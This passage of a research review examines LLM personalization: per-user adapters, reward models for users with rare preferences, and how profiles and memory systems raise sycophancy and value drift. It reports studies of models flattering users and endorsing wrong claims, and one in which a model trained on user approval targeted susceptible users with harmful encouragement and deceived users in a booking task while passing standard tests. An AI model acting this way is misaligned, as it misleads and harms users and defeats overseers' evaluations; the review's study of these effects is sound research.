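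LaMP measures how well a model imitates a user, which differs from how well it satisfies them. Someone who writes long emails may want short answers from an assistant, but a model that noticed this would not score higher on LaMP. A good headline can also share few words with the one the user wrote. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) uses a successor, LaMP-QA, which is closer to what an assistant does. LaMP-QA pairs each user's question with a list of points the user would expect a good answer to cover.

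### How much of an adapter is personal

Training a separate adapter for every user repeats a lot of work. Sui and colleagues looked for shared directions of change in adapters trained independently for different people. Thirty-two directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in adapters for people held out for testing, while random directions accounted for less than 1%.

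They then built LINEUP, in which all users share a bank of 32 small adapters. The user's history and the current request determine which four to combine. The system trains only eight weights per person, compared with about 4.2 million for a private adapter. LINEUP scored highest on all six tasks, with 64.5% on film tags against 61.9% for private adapters. Without the eight personal weights, its film-tag score fell only to 63.4%.

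LINEUP also works with little data. In a news-sorting task, the model without personalization was right 78.3% of the time. With one record of the user's history, private adapters reached 79.3% and LINEUP reached 80.6%. According to *PLUME* (2026), a full adapter has so many weights that it overfits when a user has few or poor-quality examples, which likely explains the difference.

The benefit of sharing is less clear for outlier users. The bank contains patterns common to many people, and between a third and a half of the changes in a typical private adapter lay outside the 32 shared directions. Some of that remainder is surely noise, but some may reflect what sets an unusual writer apart. Sui and colleagues report averages over users, which can't distinguish the two.

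### Rare preferences in simulated users

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalized reward models serve people with rare preferences, using two collections of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, existing reward models stand in for people, and the rare group was the 15% whose preferences had the least support from others. In DSP, three rare types each made up 5% of users, and two common types made up 25% and 60%. The table shows how often each model predicted which of two answers the user chose. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

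| Reward model | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO), which infers taste from past choices | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Variational preference learning, which computes a vector from past choices | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Learned vector for each user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
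| The same, with extra weight on rare users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Specialist tuned on rare users | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

The learned vectors helped rare users most, raising accuracy by 14 points in one collection and 38 in the other, while accuracy for common users hardly changed. Rare users still ended up 19 and 9 points behind common users. For rare users, the two methods that infer taste from past choices beat the pooled model by at most a couple of points in DSP and did worse than it in Personal-LLM. An accuracy of 34% means the model got these users' preferences backwards about twice as often as it got them right. A method described as personalized can therefore still give outlier users the majority's answer.

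The specialist was best for rare users by a wide margin, but using it requires knowing who they are. PAFO trains such specialists and then trains one model to reproduce each specialist's reward gaps for that specialist's own group. This model needs group labels only during training, so users don't have to be identified afterwards, but it was 8 to 12 points less accurate for rare users than their specialist.

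Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment with Personal-LLM. One of their eight simulated users agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled reward model failed this user, while a separate reward model trained on the user's own choices preserved their preferences. A shared model with a learned vector for each user preserved them only partly. But averaged over all users, the shared model outperformed separate models by up to 6%. As in the toy model of pause lengths, the method with the best average was not the best for the outlier.

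Separate models need a lot of data. In the same study, tuning a reward model to one simulated user also lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. For new users with 30 to 300 recorded choices, GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on all the data. This result is also an average, and it is hard to reconcile with GPO's results for rare users in Zhao and colleagues' experiment unless typical users account for most of the success.

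Simulated users make the problem simpler than it is, because real people often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice and simulated users never do. The experimenters also choose how many minorities exist and how much their tastes differ, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much a real outlier would benefit.

### Real people's writing and choices

Tests on real reviews suggest that unusual writers gain more from personalization. In *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write Amazon reviews in the style of particular customers. Their method compares a customer's past reviews with what four representative customers wrote about the same products, summarizes the differences, and adds the summary to the prompt. For film and television reviews, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.228 without personal data, 0.284 with retrieval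 and 0.294 with this method.

They then split customers by how far their reviews lay from the average, and the more distant half gained more. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) repeated the comparison with a related method and got the same result. But half of all customers is a very broad definition of unusual. The distance reflects what people write about as well as how they write, and the more distant half could still get worse text than typical customers despite the larger gain.

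The standard dataset of people's choices between an assistant's answers is PRISM, which recorded conversations between about 1,500 people and various language models. Personalization has improved predictions on PRISM very little. Cai and colleagues tested reward models on 1,287 of the participants. The pooled Bradley–Terry model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, six earlier personalized methods predicted between 61.5% and 64.4%, and their own method predicted 65.3%. For people whose choices were not in the training data, their method predicted 65.2% when given a few examples from each person, compared with 64.2% for the pooled model.

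PRISM has little data per person, with a median of six conversations. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that few participants judged the same answers, because the collection was designed to avoid overlap between people and prompts. That makes it hard to tell whether two people disagree or just saw different material.

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which was about 38% even with their method. Chance could produce a figure this low even if the model did not misjudge people with rare tastes. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. Giving hard-to-predict users extra weight in training raised the figure for new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

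A second real collection, of people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, has more data per person but less disagreement. Cai and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.6% with 100 training choices from each of 20 people. Dong and colleagues found that the collection's five most prolific judges agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time. None of the five is a clear outlier, so personalization has little to correct.

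People also can't show their preferences if the answers they choose between are too similar. Someone who wants blunt replies, for example, can't show it by choosing between two long, warm ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that language models' default answers are too similar for a reward model to learn diverse preferences from them. The paper therefore introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between answers deliberately generated to differ. The median participant completed 26 conversations, at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

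Researchers could use the shared prompts in Community Alignment to find people whose choices are rare, then test whether personalization helps them more than it helps others. None of the studies above did this with real people's choices between answers. The evidence that outlier users gain more comes from simulated people and from models imitating reviews, and it is too limited to show how much a real person with rare preferences would gain from a personalized assistant.

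### Leaving it to a better general model

A user can also tell a general model what they want. In the Bradley–Terry example, the pooled reward model gets the minority's preference wrong because both groups send the same request. If a user adds "be brief and blunt", the request is different, and most people who write that presumably prefer the blunt draft. The pooled model can then learn the right answer for them without any personal weights.

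A system also learns a user's preference faster from an instruction than from choices. In the two-type example, an outlier had to reject the common answer three times before the system could be nearly certain of their type, while one sentence stating the preference would have been enough. If the user has not stated a preference, the assistant can ask, or it can offer a warm draft and a blunt one. Reading two drafts takes longer, but the outlier gets the answer they want before the system has any history to learn from.

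In their comparisons, Sui and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues infer users' preferences from past behaviour and never let users state them. They also use old, small models, such as Llama 2 7B. Dong and colleagues found that this model, given three of a user's past choices in its input, predicted new ones little better than chance. Current assistants are much better at using their input, so these results probably underestimate how well both instructions and retrieved examples work.

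Personal adapters may even interfere with instructions. For example, a user whose adapter has learned a chatty style may need a formal letter. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) observes that existing methods often provide no way to control, when the model is used, how personal style and the current task combine.

A better general model does not help with tastes that people cannot put into words. Length and tone are easy to request, but a reader may consistently prefer one explanation to another without knowing why. Size alone does not seem to reveal such tastes. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that, on PRISM, a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion weights predicted 63.3% of choices and one with 70 billion predicted 63.4%.

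*P-GenRM* writes out the criteria it infers a person applies, such as depth, nuance or openness, before it scores an answer. A user could in principle read and correct this list, which nobody can do with a vector or a set of adapter weights.

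## How personalization feeds sycophancy

A user's profile may record a preference for short, blunt answers along with their politics, their beliefs about medicine and their side of a family quarrel. An assistant should adapt its style to the preference without letting the beliefs change which claims it treats as true. In most experiments so far, however, giving a model this kind of information has made it agree more often with users who were wrong.

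### When agreement is a fault

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, a model protects the user's self-image by flattering them or agreeing too readily. In perspective sycophancy, it adopts the user's viewpoint too heavily, for instance by explaining a tax policy in conservative terms because the user is conservative, without openly endorsing anything.

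Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They first label each claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or a matter of faith or values, and then judge the answer against the label. In one of their examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. An answer that calls the question "complex and still debated" is sycophantic, even though it never says the user is right, because the evidence is not divided.

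Perspective sycophancy is harder to judge because a policy has no single correct explanation. For personal conflicts, researchers can test for sycophancy without deciding who was right. They present the same conflict from each side in turn, and if the model supports both people, its answers contradict each other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this contradiction as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation.

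*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an earlier study in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair a relationship.

### Approval as a training signal

The best-known case of sycophancy came from an update to a general model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

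OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory, which stores information about users, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

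None of the tests required for releasing the update measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users. Checking personalization only by user approval creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

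OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. It also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities, because no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Offering that choice need not repeat the problem, because a user who selects a blunt personality is asking for a style, whereas a system that learns from ratings may learn that the user likes to be told they are right.

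To measure how strongly people's choices favor agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three datasets of choices between answers and graded how much each answer validated the user. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted. In Community Alignment, people chose among the deliberately varied answers described in the last section. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more validating one, minus the share in which it was the less validating one.

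| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and a tie was the most common result in all three collections. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored validation when a user's moral claim was wrong, and a reward model would learn the most harmful lesson from those cases. Much of the overall preference comes from claims that deserved agreement, though a model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from them. The researchers did not train models on these choices, so the effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

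All three collections pool many people's choices. When a reward model is fitted to one person who always rewards agreement, there are no other users' choices to offset that preference.

### Automated graders

During training, developers increasingly use language models to grade answers against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A rubric can reward agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

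They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 20 such values. For each value, one copy learned from a rubric that emphasized it and another from one that emphasized its opposite. Each copy wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge scored them against the rubric, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The gap between the first two groups was still growing, from 1.1 points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

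The researchers picked these values because judges using them tended to favor sycophantic answers. Twenty values chosen at random gave gaps in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can cause sycophancy, not that rubrics usually do. This matters for personalization because some systems, such as P-GenRM in the last section, write a separate list of criteria for each user. If a list says that someone values supportive answers, the grader has to decide whether correcting the user counts as support. None of these studies tested personal rubrics.

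### Reading about the user before answering

A model can become more sycophantic after training because of what it reads about the user. To test this with real conversation histories, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an answer as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without personal information, then the change in percentage points when the model read a student's conversations or a short profile distilled from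 them.

| Model | No personal information | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Adding a profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user from under a third to roughly three quarters. GPT 4.1 Mini already sided with the user so often that its rate had little room to rise. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. The result for Llama is less reliable because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

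Perspective sycophancy, unlike flattery, requires a model to know the user's views, and it followed a different pattern. Two models explained policies on ten US political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their views on a four-point scale. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But the match was closer when the model could work out the student's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model's guess was very accurate than when it had none.

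### Whether it has to be the right person's profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of information about the user from the effect of additional text. They wrote 3,298 test messages from 953 invented users, with each message designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model. Fourteen models answered each message with various kinds of material in their context.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
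|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 |
| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when about 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message.

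Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect seems to depend on whether the profile's content is relevant to the message. This does not prove that the model was trying to please a particular person. The researchers wrote each message to suit its persona, so a matching profile may contain background that makes the claim seem more credible, such as relevant work experience, and a model could agree for that reason.

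Another person's conversation increased agreement even though it contained nothing about the user. This suggests a second cause that has little to do with identity. Perhaps a long, friendly exchange about someone's life sets a tone that the model continues, while a long exchange about mathematics sets a more critical one. The experiment does not isolate tone, and Jain and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. In their study, unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks increased agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

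A third experiment also suggests that the user's particular traits matter less than one might expect. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with no personal data, with a profile, with memories retrieved from invented past conversations, and with both a profile and memories. The profiles, some taken from Reddit posts and some invented, listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, mood and a preference. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a low score means the answer moved a long way toward the user's preferences. The scores for six of the models are below.

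| Model | No personal data | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8 | 40.1 | 87.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 46.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |

Every model scored lower with a profile, and 11 of the 13 lost more than half their score. Memories alone usually did less damage.

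The researchers then took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different profiles of personal information. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. Only 5.5% of the questions were profile-specific, meaning that at most a quarter of the profiles produced it. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of answers switched to the opposite side. The models tended to follow whatever preference they read, so nearly any user could trigger the bias, and the stated preference decided its direction.

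This may also explain why another person's profile had so little effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. The user's claim was fixed in the message, and a stranger's profile gave the model no extra reason to accept it. Wang and colleagues instead measured movement toward whichever profile the model had read, so any profile could have an effect.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The 45-point increase, the 7-point increase and the near-total collapse in some of Wang and colleagues' scores measure different things.

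| Study | What counts as a fault | Starting level | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Advice that suggests no wrongdoing by a user who was in the wrong | 30–73% of answers | 81.5% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Failing to challenge a claim that needs it | 0.2–47.9% of answers | About 92% |
| Wang and colleagues | Moving toward the user's preferences, compared with a general answer | Scores of 49–100 | 84.8% |

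Wang and colleagues define sycophancy most broadly. They count a shift toward the user's preference as a change for the worse even if the preference is reasonable, though they acknowledge that some shifts may be welcome. Their results are closer to those of the other studies on Reddit posts in which the writer was clearly at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly supported the writer 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding one raised this by 19.5%.

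Jain and colleagues limited the advice to 75 words, which left little room for qualifications, and a single mild criticism was enough to change the verdict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues averaged over 14 models, including some Claude models that almost never agreed inappropriately. Random judging errors would make the differences look smaller, but a judge that counts a warm tone as agreement could exaggerate them, because a profile tends to make answers warmer.

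The test material also differs from ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their invented people express preferences more clearly than real ones, so their figures probably overstate the effect. Jain and colleagues had real users but could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, which are not available through developers' interfaces. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* adds that results from these interfaces may not match those from consumer chat products. The evidence that personalization increases sycophancy is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much, and no single percentage describes the increase.

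### How memory systems lose the correction

In Jain and colleagues' study, most models became more sycophantic when given a short profile than when given the conversations it came from. A likely reason, reported in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), is that memory systems often store what the user said and drop the assistant's reply.

The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief and an assistant responds, then asked models a related question with a known answer. Each model was given either the whole conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 41.2% with a memory system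 called Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 1.6% and 40.2%. Crowd workers strongly agreed on the answers, so these questions were not open dilemmas.

On science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. Models may be less likely to handle a mistaken belief as a preference when it is about chemistry than when it is about how to treat people. But memory can also increase sycophancy on factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on factual questions about which the user held a familiar but wrong belief. The model gave the answer that belief suggested 18.7% of the time with no memory, and between 32% and 43% of the time with seven memory systems that stored the belief.

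With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was 42.1% when the user held on to a belief after the assistant criticized it, and 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. A system that stores only the user's words can record a change of mind, but not the assistant's good objection if the user ignored it. Correct beliefs also had a strong influence. On moral questions, they led models that had been wrong to switch to the right answer in most cases, so deleting every belief from memory would also remove some help.

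Models may also rely too heavily on what a memory system retrieves. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions built around 20 people's long conversation histories. With memory, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements fell from 81.0 to between 37.8 and 44.4, depending on the memory system. Across all the tasks, which also covered irrelevant and repetitive use of personal details, models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention is only an indirect sign of influence. However, the memory systems also retrieved material for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, so the models often received personal details they did not need.

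In 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect on sycophancy. These results suggest a stronger effect, but they do not directly contradict that statement because none of the studies tested ChatGPT's memory system.

### People with unusual beliefs

None of these studies measured whether personalization makes models agree more with rare beliefs than with common ones. It could, because a model has probably seen many corrections of a popular myth, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space, and few corrections of a mistake that hardly anyone makes. But the effect could also be weaker for rare beliefs, since a rare belief may conflict with so much of what the model has learned that a user's profile cannot outweigh it.

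The closest evidence comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 200 sycophancy questions about professional, ideological, cultural, health, financial and identity-related beliefs. The median failure rate was 97%, but the researchers had searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. Models did worst when a memory gave them an opening to validate the user's identity. The benchmark sorts beliefs by subject, so it puts unusual and common identities in the same category.

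Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or political views, but their sample of 38 students was too small to rule out moderate differences. Wang and colleagues found that most sycophancy appears with most profiles, which suggests that outlier users face much the same risk as everyone else. But their personas varied in ordinary attributes such as age and profession, not in how rare their beliefs were.

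Willingness to hear criticism mattered more than any of these traits. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without personalization, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. Someone who asks for blunt answers may therefore get less sycophancy, if the model takes this as an invitation to disagree and not just a request to be brief. A person who has often had to defend an unusual belief may sound closed to disagreement and get more sycophancy.

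Models can also make the opposite error with outlier users, correcting them when they are right. An experience can sound implausible just because few people share it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues told their graders not to label a claim as a sign of distorted thinking because it was unusual, stigmatized or hard to prove. But their main score counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that challenged every unusual user could do well on it. To find out whether personalization affects outlier users differently, researchers would need to test common and rare claims that are equally well supported, with and without a matching user profile, and count both kinds of error.

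*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites earlier work in which sycophancy differed between Arabic and English. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Bensal and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all tested in English, so there is also no basis for estimating the risk to someone who uses an assistant in Fon.

### Whether newer models are less affected

The most recent models in the experiments above include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is still an open question how much personalization affects the newer models mentioned in earlier sections, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

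Some of the newer models tested were more resistant. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' study, and Claude 4.6 Opus showed the smallest effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. But resistance in one test does not always carry over to another. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave in when it read a whole conversation, but gave in 40% of the time when it read Mem0's extracts. A provider that replaces its model or its memory system would need to test the combination again.

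### Remedies

The most promising remedy tested is to preserve the correction. Bensal and colleagues compared three changes to Mem0 and checked whether each made it worse at its ordinary use, recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
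| Assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Extracts replaced by summaries of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries cut sycophancy by more than two thirds without reducing recall, and they were about as short as the extracts, so the improvement did not come from extra text. Neither of the two best versions is ready for a product, because including the assistant's replies often caused Mem0 to record the correction as the user's belief, and the summaries could not reconcile new information with old. The researchers tested the changes only on Mem0.

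Another approach is to use a profile only when it is relevant. Wang and colleagues had models reason about whether the personal information was necessary before answering. This worked well against irrelevant personalization, such as telling a retired police officer that GDP is like a city's crime statistics. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that measure rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. The method was less effective against sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20.3 to 48.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.4 to 21.0, still far below their scores of 99.5 and 55.1 without personal data.

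The test for sycophancy should be how the model uses a user's belief, not whether the belief is relevant. A mistaken belief about a medicine is highly relevant to a question about that medicine. It can help the assistant explain where the user went wrong, but it is not evidence about the medicine. Even a harmless preference does not suit every task. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who likes concise writing but needs a team report with detailed requirements.

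General warnings can make a model too cautious. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy with the full conversation rose by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence. But on tasks where it should have used the user's preferences, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the memory setups. Asking "Are you sure?" reduced average accuracy by 10 to 28 points in every setup. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with filters. Those that improved the overall score most, by up to 20%, reduced useful recall by up to 8.5%. Gentler filters preserved recall but improved the score by at most 6.7%.

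An assistant may also be able to detect its own sycophancy by comparing its draft reply with one written without the user's profile. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of people's actions and opinions with their replies to those same people. Models that had independently judged an action wrong often left that judgment out of the reply. In Llama, 46.8% of disagreements became partial agreement. Jain and colleagues propose comparing replies with and without the profile to detect sycophancy, but neither study measured how much this would reduce sycophancy.

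For the user who wants blunt answers, the simplest option is to store that preference as an instruction about style and leave beliefs out of the profile. This gives up some useful personalization, and no experiment here compared it with a full profile. A comparison would have to measure lost benefits as well as sycophancy. PersistBench includes 100 questions that a model can answer properly only by using its memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

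## Value drift in models tuned to one user

Value drift is when a model's behavior gradually moves away from its released standards as the provider fits it to a user. For example, if a provider keeps training an assistant on one user's approval, the assistant can start to agree too readily, and this tendency can last and grow. When a user profile causes the same behavior, removing the profile returns the assistant to normal.

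Two other changes need separate evidence. Using an assistant may change the user's own views, even if the assistant's weights never change. The model and the user may also reinforce each other's drift in the same direction.

Some departures from the released model are welcome, such as blunter answers for a user who wants them. Wang and colleagues point out that matching a person's mood may suit a companionship app but not a factual question. The standards that matter here are honesty, willingness to correct the user, and refusal to help with serious harm.

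### The feedback loop

In this loop, the user rates an answer, the provider updates the model on the rating, and the new answers influence what the user believes and wants, which affects the next ratings. The feedback doesn't have to be an explicit rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from whatever the user writes next, and warns that continual personalization without guardrails could let users steer a model toward unsafe or manipulative behavior.

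| Step | What a provider can measure | How it can interrupt the loop |
|---|---|---|
| The user rates an answer | Whether high ratings go to flattery and agreement | Leave out ratings of answers about facts or morals |
| The provider updates the model | How far its answers have moved from the released model's | Limit the movement, or reject the update |
| The answers influence the user | Changes in views, through repeated surveys | Show the released model's answer as well |

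The last step is the hardest to measure because people's views also change for reasons unconnected with the assistant.

A simple calculation shows what keeps the loop going. Put the assistant's answers, m, and the user's views, u, on one scale, such as distrust of doctors, with both starting at 0. Each update moves the assistant a fraction a of the way toward the answer the user would rate highest. Reading the answers moves the user a fraction b of the way toward the assistant. Suppose the user's favorite answer lies a distance δ beyond their own view, because they enjoy hearing it put more strongly:

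new m = m + a(u + δ − m)

new u = u + b(m − u).

After a while, the user and the assistant both move by abδ/(a + b) per round. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and δ = 1, they move 0.083 per round, or one full unit every 12 rounds. If a, b or δ is zero, neither keeps drifting. For instance, an assistant that copies a user's views exactly stays where the user is. The calculation leaves out friends, news and experience, which can pull a real user back.

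### What users reward

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first two steps. It invited back 530 people who had rated assistants' answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama assistant without knowing which was which. The first was untuned, the second was trained on everybody's pooled ratings, the third had the same training plus a learned vector for each person, and the fourth was given a written description of the person.

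People rated both tuned versions higher than the untuned one, the pooled version by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale and the personal version by 5.8. An automated grader also found the tuned versions more sycophantic, by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63. Users gave higher ratings to answers with either trait. With answer length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

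These increases are for the two tuned versions combined, so they show an effect of training on ratings, but the personal vector may have added nothing to it. The experiment also covered only one update, so it didn't test whether the traits would keep growing after retraining on the new ratings.

Real use shows a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users who submitted feedback gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

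But users differ in whether they prefer a sycophantic assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. The other 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging one, so training on their ratings might cause much less drift.

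### Models that single out susceptible users

In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) put Llama 3 8B, a small open model, through several rounds of rating and updating, training it on approval from users played by other language models. In one setting, users described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved of encouragement to continue.

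Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their habits, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most approval because the two groups rewarded different answers.

Tests that average results across users can miss this for two reasons. First, if the model gives harmful answers to half the requests from the susceptible 2%, only 1% of answers across all users are harmful, which a small test could easily overlook. The second problem is worse. Standard test questions usually don't include information about the user, so without the cues that trigger the behavior, the model may pass no matter how many questions the test contains. In the 2% experiment, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from those of the original model.

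The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out conversations it judged harmful helped in some settings. In a booking task, however, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

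The simulated users were simpler than real ones, and their descriptions made the susceptible group fairly easy to recognize. However, Williams and colleagues got similar results without telling the model that these users were gullible. They expect separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse. A susceptible user's adapter trains only on that user's approval, so it doesn't have to learn which users reward bad advice, as a shared model does.

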